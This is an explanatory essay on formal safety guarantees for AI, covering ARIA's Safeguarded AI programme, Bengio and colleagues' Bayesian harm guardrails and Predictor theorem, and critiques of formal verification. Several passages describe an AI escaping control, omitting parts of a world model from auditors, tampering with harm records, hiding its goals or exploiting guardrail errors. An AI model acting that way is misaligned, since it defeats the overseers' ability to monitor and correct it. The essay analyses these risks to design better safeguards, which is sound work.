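But writing an assumption down doesn't establish how likely it is to be true. The authors mention fault trees, a standard tool of safety engineering. In a fault tree, if two redundant components each fail at most once in $n$ cases and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in $n^2$. Suppose a car's camera and its laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. If fog blinds both at once, the figure could be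 as high as one in a thousand. Stating the independence assumption in the safety case is useful because readers can see what needs checking, but someone still has to test the car in fog to learn whether the assumption is true.

When a guarantee rests on a longer list of assumptions, a single assumption without a defensible probability leaves the whole guarantee without one, and the list omits any assumptions that nobody noticed. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is unreliable. This works where data can constrain the estimate. Elsewhere the estimate has to come from somebody's judgement, as does the $\epsilon$ in their correction $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Replacing the probabilities with a set of possible worlds only adds another assumption without a number, that the true world is in the set.

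The reply also doesn't show that the assumptions behind world models are more likely to be true than those behind tests. If every strategy rests on assumptions, it follows only that world models are no worse than tests in this respect. The authors also make the stronger claim that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by any means. That is plausible if "world model" includes any justified belief about consequences, such as the belief that a computer without a network connection can't send email. But in that broad sense, people who rely on ordinary safety measures have world models too, and the argument gives them no reason to write formal ones.

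### Does a dangerous AI imply a usable world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the sceptic by arguing that, in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI escapes human control because it can devise complicated plans and carry them out reliably. Such an AI must be able to predict the effects of its actions. So if AI systems can be powerful enough to seriously endanger humanity, it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

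This is a good reply to the objection that chaos makes the world unpredictable in principle, since chaos would hamper the AI too. It is a weaker reason to think the verifier will have an adequate model.

The AI's knowledge of the world may exist only in its weights, where nobody can audit it, which puts it at level 0 or 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' own scale. People could ask the AI to write the model out, but an AI with bad intentions could leave out exactly the part that matters, and human auditors would have to notice the omission. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they use classes of possible behaviours instead. But they observe that a world model can be much simpler than a good policy, just as the rules of chess, which fit on a page, are much simpler than a winning strategy. People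 may therefore be able to read a world model even when they can't read the AI. It is unclear how far this extends beyond chess, because nobody has a set of rules for how a city or a market reacts.

A planner and a verifier also need different kinds of accuracy. A planner needs only one plan that works, so it can avoid whatever it doesn't understand, and it can correct its course as it sees what happens. A verifier that has to prove a failure probability below one in a million must account for all the ways the system could fail, including events that happen once in ten thousand cases. The planner can ignore such events, because a plan that works nine times out of ten is already dangerous. An AI could therefore predict well enough to be a threat even if nobody, including the AI, had a model good enough for the proof.

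### ARIA's programme, from gatekeeper to cybersecurity

The largest practical attempt described here is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA set up the programme under David Dalrymple to build the necessary tools. It originally promised the kind of quantitative guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

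*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. Adapted frontier models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and would search for proofs of probability bounds. Developers would train the agent to be easy to verify, and a more cautious backup policy would take over whenever verification failed. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted to show that such a system could outperform existing operations and be more robust in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid.

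The demonstration had a political purpose. Dalrymple used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that rival states and companies could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees if two conditions held. The research would have to take less than about 15 years, and the guaranteed systems would have to deliver more than about 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. A successful programme was meant to persuade the states and companies that both conditions held.

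Its technical targets were world models at levels 2 to 4 and verifiers at levels 7 to 9. Level 7 is below the minimum that Dalrymple and colleagues set for strong guarantees. Dalrymple had widened the target beyond sound bounds to include estimates that are only guaranteed to become correct eventually, if they use adversarial training.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the thesis, set out a different plan in May 2026:

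| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A gatekeeper that confines AI agents to proven limits | Open-source tools with which AI agents produce formally verified software, designs and models |
| Machine-learning research | A major effort at one institution | None; £18m goes to the tools instead |
| First applications | Candidates included power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
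| Route to wider safety | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind guarantees | A more resilient society |
| Certificates | Several kinds, including reach-avoid supermartingales | Several kinds, including reach-avoid supermartingales |
| Example of a harm specification | A bound relative to doing nothing | A bound relative to doing nothing |

The last two rows haven't changed. Both versions list the certificates of Žikelić and colleagues among the kinds of evidence the tools should handle. Both also give as an example a bound on harm relative to a world in which the AI does nothing. In the 2024 version, this bound counts only injuries to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had not acted. If a storm would have cut off a hospital's power anyway, the blackout doesn't count against the grid controller. The baseline needs some care, because a grid that nobody controls soon fails, so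 the comparison, taken literally, could excuse almost any blackout the controller causes.

ARIA attributed the changes to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said he had cancelled the machine-learning part because every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills by default. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have selected none of the applicants.

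In 2026 ARIA dropped a planned call for projects that would have put guaranteed AI systems in charge of physical operations. The projects were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat interface. According to ARIA, rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A safer way of deploying AI offers little protection against people who can use openly available high-risk systems. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to attack.

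None of these reasons is a failure of the mathematics. But the 2024 plan depended on a convincing demonstration in time to influence how companies deploy AI, and ARIA no longer counts on that. The gatekeeper was also meant to prove things about how an AI agent behaves in the physical world, but the first projects will mostly prove things about software, with AI finding the proofs. Ammann still wants to reach physical systems later, and her thesis discusses certificates for a neural network that controls a power grid.

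Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because its world model is unusually easy to write. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20m call for proposals, covers only "pure cyber", meaning attacks that send bits through wires to code running on hardware. ARIA argues that in this domain one can in principle describe every route of attack. If a proof confines a program to its specified behaviour, no attack of this kind remains. The definition is narrow and excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

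ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may omit real routes of attack, and that the trusted components may depend on assumptions that fail in use. It therefore wants an independent red team to attack each verified system for one week in every eight-week cycle. Because the proofs cover only behaviour within the model, these attacks are a practical way to look for mistakes in the model itself, including explicit assumptions that are false.

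The call also tests whether AI can greatly reduce the work of proving software correct. Engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues in which language models had to write verified programs from formal specifications alone. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean, a proof assistant.

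Since then ARIA has announced eight cybersecurity projects, with £22m in total, on topics ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The next deadline for proposals is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. The early projects on physical operations are continuing to their scheduled end. In one of them, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models that might one day serve as a starting point for a guarantee.

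## The case for bounding harm over many candidate theories

With a library of models, someone must still decide which model to trust. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes avoiding that decision with a system that would keep many theories of the world, weight each one by how well it explains the data, and judge an action by the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible.

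The proposal has the three components that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for. The world model is a probability distribution over theories, each of which is a complete probabilistic account of how observations arise. The specification is a yes-or-no variable called harm, and every theory gives a probability of harm for a proposed action. The verifier is a guardrail program that runs before each action and blocks it if an upper bound on the probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The pendulum's certificate covered every state in advance. Bengio and colleagues consider such coverage impossible for a general system, because it has an astronomical number of possible inputs, and expect checking one action in one context to be easier.

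### A committee with one correct member

Suppose ten theories fit the available data equally well, and one of them is right, but we don't know which. Under nine of them, an action carries no risk. Under the tenth, it has a 50% probability of causing harm. The average is 5%, which is ten times too low if the tenth theory is right. The highest estimate, 50%, is an upper bound whichever theory is right.

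Real theories differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by their posterior probability, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)$$

The prior $P(\tau)$ is the weight of theory $\tau$ before any data arrive, and $P_\tau(D)$ is the probability of the observed data $D$ under $\tau$. Every theorem in the paper assumes that the true theory, $\tau^*$, is among the candidates and has a prior above zero.

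### When the observations are independent

The simplest case is a series of independent observations from a fixed distribution. Let $h(\tau)$ be the probability of harm under theory $\tau$, and let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory for which posterior times predicted harm is largest. Proposition 3.3 establishes that after some number $N$ of observations, the true probability of harm is never higher than $h(\tilde\tau)$. The proof is short. With enough data the true theory becomes the most probable one, and from then on

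$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*).$$

Dividing by the true theory's posterior gives the result.

The proposition gives no value for $N$, which depends on how quickly the data distinguish the theories. Suppose that an action causes an accident once in 1,000 trials, while a rival theory with a prior 1,000 times higher than the true theory's predicts one in 10,000. Because the true theory predicts ten times as much harm, the guardrail switches to it when its posterior exceeds a tenth of the rival's. On average that takes about 3,300 trials and about three accidents. Until then the guardrail underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

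### When the agent's actions affect the data

An agent's observations are not independent, because each action changes what the agent sees next. The paper's more general results do not assume independence, and their proof uses the same casino argument as the supermartingale certificates. Here, the quantity that cannot rise on average is one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory.

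Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair and the only rival theory gives heads a 90% chance. Both theories have a prior of 0.5, so the tracked quantity, 1 divided by the fair theory's posterior, starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the fair theory's posterior falls to 0.36 and the quantity rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to 0.83 and the quantity falls to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average after the flip is still 2.

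By the casino argument, the quantity has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever growing by a factor of $1/\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, which is Proposition 4.2. The bound on harm follows immediately. The true theory is one of the candidates, so the largest product of posterior and predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's own product. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action, this gives Proposition 4.3:

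$$h(\tau^*) \;\le\; \frac{\max_i\, P(\tau_i \mid D)\,h(\tau_i)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the true theory's prior is 0.01, the denominator is 0.0005, so the guardrail has to multiply its estimate by 2,000. Whenever the largest product exceeds 0.0005, the bound is above 1 and uninformative. More data do not reduce the factor of 2,000, so even if the true theory's posterior reached 1, the bound would be 2,000 times the true risk.

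Proposition 4.5 removes the factor by changing how the guardrail uses the posterior. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in this set at every step. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

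The difference can be large. Suppose there are two theories with priors of 0.99 and 0.01, and the data have moved the posteriors to 0.98 and 0.02. The likelier theory puts an action's probability of harm at one in a million, and the other puts it at 1%. With $\delta$ at 0.05, and allowing for either theory to be true, the rules give:

| Rule | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.02% |
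| Proposition 4.3 | at most 40% |
| Proposition 4.5 | at most 1% |

An ordinary Bayesian forecast would use the average, which is 50 times too low if the less likely theory is true. Proposition 4.5 gives by far the better of the two bounds, but Bengio and colleagues warn that working out which theories belong in the set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

Unlike the pendulum's proof, this bound has a $\delta$, and a $\delta$ of 0.05 leaves up to a 5% chance that the bound fails at some point in the run. To support a claim of one failure in a million, $\delta$ would have to be below one in a million, and with a prior of 0.01 that means an $\alpha$ below one in 100 million. Later data also can't always correct for an unlucky observation. In an example with two theories from the paper's appendix, an unlucky first observation lowers the true theory's posterior, which never recovers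 because both theories make the same predictions from then on.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a problem small enough for exact Bayesian calculation. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot-machine arms, for up to 25 steps. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features. Its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all theories start with equal priors. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers arms with high rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety.

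The guardrails block any arm whose estimated probability of explosion is above a threshold $C$. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, they performed as follows:

| Guardrail | Source of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true theory, which a real system would not know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Posterior average | All theories, weighted | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones; generally less reward than cheating |
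| Proposition 3.3 | The theory with the largest product | Very cautious, although the data are not independent |
| Proposition 4.5, $\alpha$ near 0 | The worst theory in a large set | Rejects almost everything; few deaths, little reward |
| Proposition 4.5, middling $\alpha$ | The worst theory in a smaller set | Close to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Proposition 4.5, $\alpha$ near 1 | The worst of very few theories | Rarely rejects anything; frequent deaths |

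Even perfect knowledge of the risk did not help much at a threshold of 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk together give a 93% chance of an explosion.

The theorem covers only small, cautious values of $\alpha$. The true theory's prior is 1/1,024, so a $\delta$ of 0.05 requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and with $\alpha$ above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The more useful middle settings are presumably far above 0.001. At larger values of $\alpha$, the estimate exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem requires, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low.

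### Caution against usefulness

This trade-off would also affect a general system. A theory might agree with the truth about everything so far but also predict that pressing a certain button tomorrow will cause a disaster. Nobody can refute it without pressing the button, so the ratio of its posterior to the truth's stays equal to the ratio of their priors. In the example with an $\alpha$ of 0.0005, the guardrail ignores the button theory only if that theory's prior is less than about 1/2,000 of the truth's.

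One common kind of prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down, which lowers the weight of the button theory because of its extra clause. But if the true theory takes $n$ bits, its prior is $2^{-n}$, and $\alpha$ has to be below $\delta \cdot 2^{-n}$. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the guardrail then keeps roughly every such theory whose extra clause is shorter than $n+4$ bits, so the clause could be as long as the entire true theory. A guardrail that met the theorem's condition would therefore have to account for an enormous number of imaginary disasters, and would probably block almost everything.

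A cautious bound has benefits that an average over theories lacks. For example, a theory in which the harm variable means "harm occurred" and one in which it means "somebody recorded harm" fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the data start to fit the wrong theory better. A small enough $\alpha$ is likely to keep both theories in the set until the tampering starts, so the guardrail could block the first act of tampering, provided the true theory counts it as harm.

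Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among six open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help. Three others are computational. The system has to estimate the posterior efficiently, find the cautious theory while running, and use partial theories, since a full explanation of the data would be too large to handle. The fifth problem is turning ordinary-language descriptions of harm into a variable with probabilities. The sixth is that a neural network would have to estimate all of this, and an agent might learn to exploit its errors.

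In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that these estimates can converge to the exact posterior as computation grows, without unlimited data, so more powerful computers could make the guardrail safer. This is an advantage over methods that become more dangerous with scale. But the exact posterior is only as informative as the data behind it, so more computation alone cannot refute the button theory.

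### A Predictor with no stake in its answers

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes a Bayesian guardrail in its design for Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The guardrail would assess an agent's policy during training and filter every action in deployment. The proposal leaves open whether this would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

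The guardrail could also be dangerous, because it would be a powerful neural network that might understate the harm of actions that serve a goal it acquired in training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right kind of training is unlikely to produce such a network. The argument is theoretical, with no experiments so far.

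The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It is trained to match the posterior that an ideal Bayesian would reach from a fixed dataset and a broad prior over causal models. In the paper's terms, an honest Predictor approximates that posterior regardless of the effects of its answers, though those answers may still be wrong.

Two features of the training should keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, the dataset separates facts from reports, so it records as fact that a claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025, and the Predictor treats the claim as a hypothesis. Second, the Predictor is trained to explain why people wrote the text, whereas a language model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation.

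The training is also consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning from user approval and choosing among saved versions of the network by their results in deployment. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

The formal definition relies on symmetry. If one swaps future events that the prior does not distinguish and alters the Predictor to match, training must treat the altered Predictor just as it treated the original. In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves up or down one step at a time, and the published forecast influences the direction. A Predictor with the required symmetry pulls the counter towards −10 as strongly as towards +10, so it cannot steer the counter to +10 from every starting point. It could still steer the counter to 0, because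 swapping up and down leaves 0 in place.

In deployment, a guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the probability of a specified harmful event if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the event, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least a set amount. An increase of 0.7 roughly doubles a small probability, so a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts nearly the same as a rise from 1% to 2%. The rule limits how far the system can raise the risk above its background level, and it assumes that withholding an answer is safe.

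These forecasts are averages over the posterior, so this guardrail is less pessimistic than the 2024 proposal. In the example with two theories, it would use 0.02%, whereas Proposition 4.5 gives 1%. Bengio and colleagues rely on the average rising when a plausible theory predicts serious harm, and on conservative thresholds to allow for errors in the network.

### What Theorem 5.26 bounds

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit that the designers choose. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

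$$\mathbb{P}(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting Predictors into bands according to training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training raises that fraction within a band. If at most one in a billion randomly initialised Predictors in each band is dangerous, and training raises that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million at every stage of training.

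The proof only adds up the bands, so the bound's usefulness depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor in practice. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. That is plausible, though accidental correlations are hard to rule out in a large network.

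The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would require it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues give the figure only for a sense of scale. But a network uses the same weights for every query, so its errors are likely to be correlated. If one Predictor in 10,000 had a general blind spot for harm that builds up slowly, that Predictor could make all 10,000 errors, and the fraction would be one in 10,000. Fog can similarly blind a car's camera and laser scanner at the same time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the argument weakens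 if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises. Red teams could refute a claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many, but finding none would not prove it.

The argument also requires the honest posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail over the whole deployment. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, and small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers added 0.01 to the log-odds and these increases summed, the probability of harm would rise from one in a million to about 2%. Perfectly successful training would produce a dangerous Predictor if the posterior failed this condition. When the condition holds, a simpler fallback result applies without any assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. In the limit of unlimited computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes equally safe.

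Bengio and colleagues state the theorem's limits clearly. It measures danger by the posterior's forecasts rather than by what would happen, so a hazard that the dataset doesn't reveal may not count. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation, misuse by people, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. The pendulum's 92.1% limits how often the pendulum falls in the model, whereas Theorem 5.26 limits how often training produces a Predictor with one particular kind of defect. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the probability of harm.

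### What many theories add to a single noise model

The 2024 theorems improve on a proof that relies on a single noise model. A list of theories could cover the larger disturbances that the 93.3% certificate left out, gusts that last for several steps, and motor faults. The data would reduce the weight of theories that fit badly, whereas an ambiguity set doesn't shrink with new data unless somebody rebuilds it. The bound holds if any theory on the list is right, although it is weaker when the right one has a low prior.

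The remaining assumption is that the true theory has a prior above zero. If it doesn't, the posterior may never settle, and the proofs no longer apply. This condition is strict because the theorems cover only countable lists of theories. If the friction in the pendulum's joint could be any real number between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, then every exact value has a prior of zero, including the true one. An engineer could list a million rounded values instead, but the true value would almost certainly not be among them. Statisticians have results for continuous families, in which the posterior concentrates near the truth, but these need further assumptions.

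In the 2026 argument, Bengio and colleagues assume that their class of models contains a correct causal model, and they give every model in the class a positive prior. They defend this by admitting any model that people can express in language, mathematics or code, which should include every known scientific theory. This is a good reason to expect the class to contain a correct model, but a class that large has to give most of its models tiny priors. If the prior halves with each bit of a model's description, a correct model only 100 bits long would have a prior of about $10^{-30}$, and Proposition 4.3 would multiply the estimated harm by more than $10^{31}$. A model of everything relevant to an open-ended agent would take far more than 100 bits.

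Whoever chooses $\alpha$ has to assume a lower limit for the true theory's prior, because nobody knows which theory is true. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the harm bound, raises the question of whether anyone can enforce such conditions without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish. Assuming that the world has a description of at most $n$ bits is much weaker than assuming that an action is safe, so the argument isn't circular. But no observation could confirm the assumption. An engineer who is 99% sure of a single model might be 99.9% sure that a long list contains the truth, and the remaining 0.1% would still limit the safety she could claim.

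## The case that such guarantees will not reach the physical world

Drones and DNA synthesis machines come with no proof that they can't cause harm, though such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Andrew Dickson argues in his August 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that if such proofs were remotely practical, some would already exist. Formal verification means proving by deduction that a system meets a precise specification. Ammann's early 2025 *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls Dickson's essay and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the two most substantive critiques of the programme.

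### Zero failure and a bounded probability

Dickson mostly attacks guarantees of zero failure. He accepts that a model can roughly estimate how often a drone will crash, but he thinks proponents promise a failure rate of 0%. His evidence is a passage in which Tegmark and Omohundro discuss AI systems that provably never lie, escape or invent bioweapons. His reading is fair to Tegmark and Omohundro, but not to Dalrymple and colleagues. Agustín Martinez Suñe objected in the comments that the Dalrymple approach requires only a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure.

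Dickson replied that the difference hardly matters in practice. Adversaries will look for any weakness, and nobody would be reassured by a DNA machine that produces a pathogen 1% of the time, so any interesting guarantee has to be very close to 100%. He also suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one close to certainty.

He is right about the 1%. If each malicious order had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who placed 300 orders would have a 95% chance of getting the pathogen. At one in a million per order, the attacker's chance would be 0.03%. A useful bound can therefore be above zero, but it must hold for the worst order an attacker could choose. A machine that always fails on one order out of a million has an average failure rate of one in a million, yet an attacker who finds that order will succeed every time. The pendulum's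 certificate has the right form because it holds for every permitted starting state.

His suspicion about modelling effort is less convincing. In the earlier hand-worked example, the looser bound required less knowledge of the noise than the tighter one, but it is much less clear that this holds for a city or a human body.

### Proofs about symbols and claims about machines

Dickson's first challenge is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the rules of physics, chemistry and biology aren't complete enough to turn the world into such a system. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used PropCheck on the computer system that helped it land. PropCheck explores every state a design may reach, while simulations can only sample them, so it can rule out design errors for every legal input. But this check didn't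 cover the landing, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Driverless cars are a closer comparison, because they depend heavily on machine learning and companies have spent a lot on making them safe. A car has noisy sensors, interprets their data with neural networks that make mistakes, and plans its route from the result. Dickson quotes a warning from a paper co-written by Sanjit Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, that a modeller may not even know how many people and vehicles are around the car. Dickson concludes that the best we can hope for is guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour, over short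 periods.

This is a strong argument against any unconditional promise that a car won't crash. It is weaker against a probability bound, which is already stated relative to a model and can include sensor errors in the model's noise. The remaining question is how roughly the model approximates the physical world, which varies by domain.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a forum post written in reply to such sceptics, defends a narrow guarantee for cars. It relies on the formal driving rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). If a car obeys the rules, any accident it has should be someone else's fault. One commenter objected that a car could obey the rules and still drive recklessly among pedestrians if the rules were based on wrong assumptions about how pedestrians behave. The author accepted that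 such assumptions limit the proof, and added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title after a suggestion in the comments. The rules can be used to determine who is to blame for a crash, but calculating the probability of a crash would also require knowing how often other people drive badly.

The reliability of the perception step can be quantified. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a method that first proves a vehicle safe as long as its neural network's errors stay within certain limits, and then estimates statistically how reliably they do. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing such guarantees on a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier. Unlike a pure proof, the statistical estimate holds only for conditions similar to those in the sample.

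Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers already build bridges that last for centuries, using tested design rules, tables of material properties and knowledge of where their models stop being valid. He wants to encode such rules in Lean so anyone could check that a design follows them. Another commenter pointed out that the rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand, but a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules fail to cover. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and said that proofs should cover every attack available to a specified class of adversary. For a probability bound, this means that a noise model can't represent a hostile AI, because the AI would search for gaps to exploit instead of acting at random.

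A model's level of detail can also determine the result in advance. Omohundro cited the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed and killed six people after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers. A commenter replied that nobody could analyse the ship at the level of basic physics, whereas the proof is trivial on a circuit diagram because the power sources there never fail. Omohundro answered that we can't prevent physical failures in general but can bound their probability and limit the damage. This claim is more defensible than a claim of zero failure, but the failure rate of a ship's generator has to come from records of real generators, which supports Dickson's remark that engineers usually base such estimates on past results.

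### Does a world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches for inputs on which a Python program breaks a stated rule. He stresses that he is speaking for himself, not his employer. He likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but he objects that many papers claim too much for it.

He argues that Dalrymple and colleagues haven't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the world model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

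This objection applies to probability bounds as much as to proofs of zero failure. If the engineer who was 99% sure of her model investigates it and becomes 99.5% sure, the risk from a wrong model falls by up to half a percentage point. That is 10,000 times the reduction from halving a proved failure probability of one in a million. At that stage, threat modelling is the better use of her time.

But threat modelling doesn't produce a failure probability. An engineer could list every way a pendulum can fall and still not know whether it falls once in 13 runs or once in a million, because that depends on how small disturbances combine over many steps. Threat modelling also overlaps with the work of certifying a probability, since anyone who writes a world model has to decide which threats to include.

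Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the task, but he thinks the conclusions would then be irrelevant. Omohundro agrees that direct verification probably won't be practical for such networks, and proposes that a gatekeeper check a proof of each solution instead. This avoids verifying the weights, but the proof is then only as reliable as the gatekeeper's model of the world.

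The other objection concerns proposals to use AI only as a tool for building verified software. Hatfield-Dodds expects people to keep using machine learning because it will outperform explicit software at some tasks. He also thinks a tool easily becomes an agent, because a user can write a loop that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries that action out. Omohundro proposes in response to secure the infrastructure so that even a powerful agent can't subvert it. That may limit the damage, but it doesn't bound what the agent will do elsewhere.

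### The DNA synthesis machine

The dispute over what the proponents are claiming is clearest for machines that make DNA to order. Dickson cites a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to prove, for a given machine and sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound, rather than that it is zero.

Dickson thinks even this is far out of reach. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds likewise says the proposal asks for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

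One commenter called this a straw man, because the proposal was to prove narrower claims, such as that a synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro later explained that he had in mind a list of permitted sequences, approved by something like a biosafety board. The machine would make only sequences with a valid digital signature, and the proof would show that an AI can't get around this check.

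The narrower proposal is much more plausible, because it requires a proof about a machine and a list instead of a theory of human biology. But Dickson did not invent the stronger proposal, since Tegmark and Omohundro had written that a design AI would not synthesise anything unless it was provably safe for humans. A bound on harmful applications also requires some estimate of biological harm.

An approved list leaves that estimate to the board. Suppose the board wrongly approves one sequence in 100,000, and the machine has at most a one in a billion chance of making an unapproved sequence when somebody orders it. For approved orders, the risk of harm comes from the board's mistakes, and no proof about the machine can lower that risk. The proof therefore doesn't bound harm, but it is still valuable because it closes off the much easier route of ordering a known pathogen directly.

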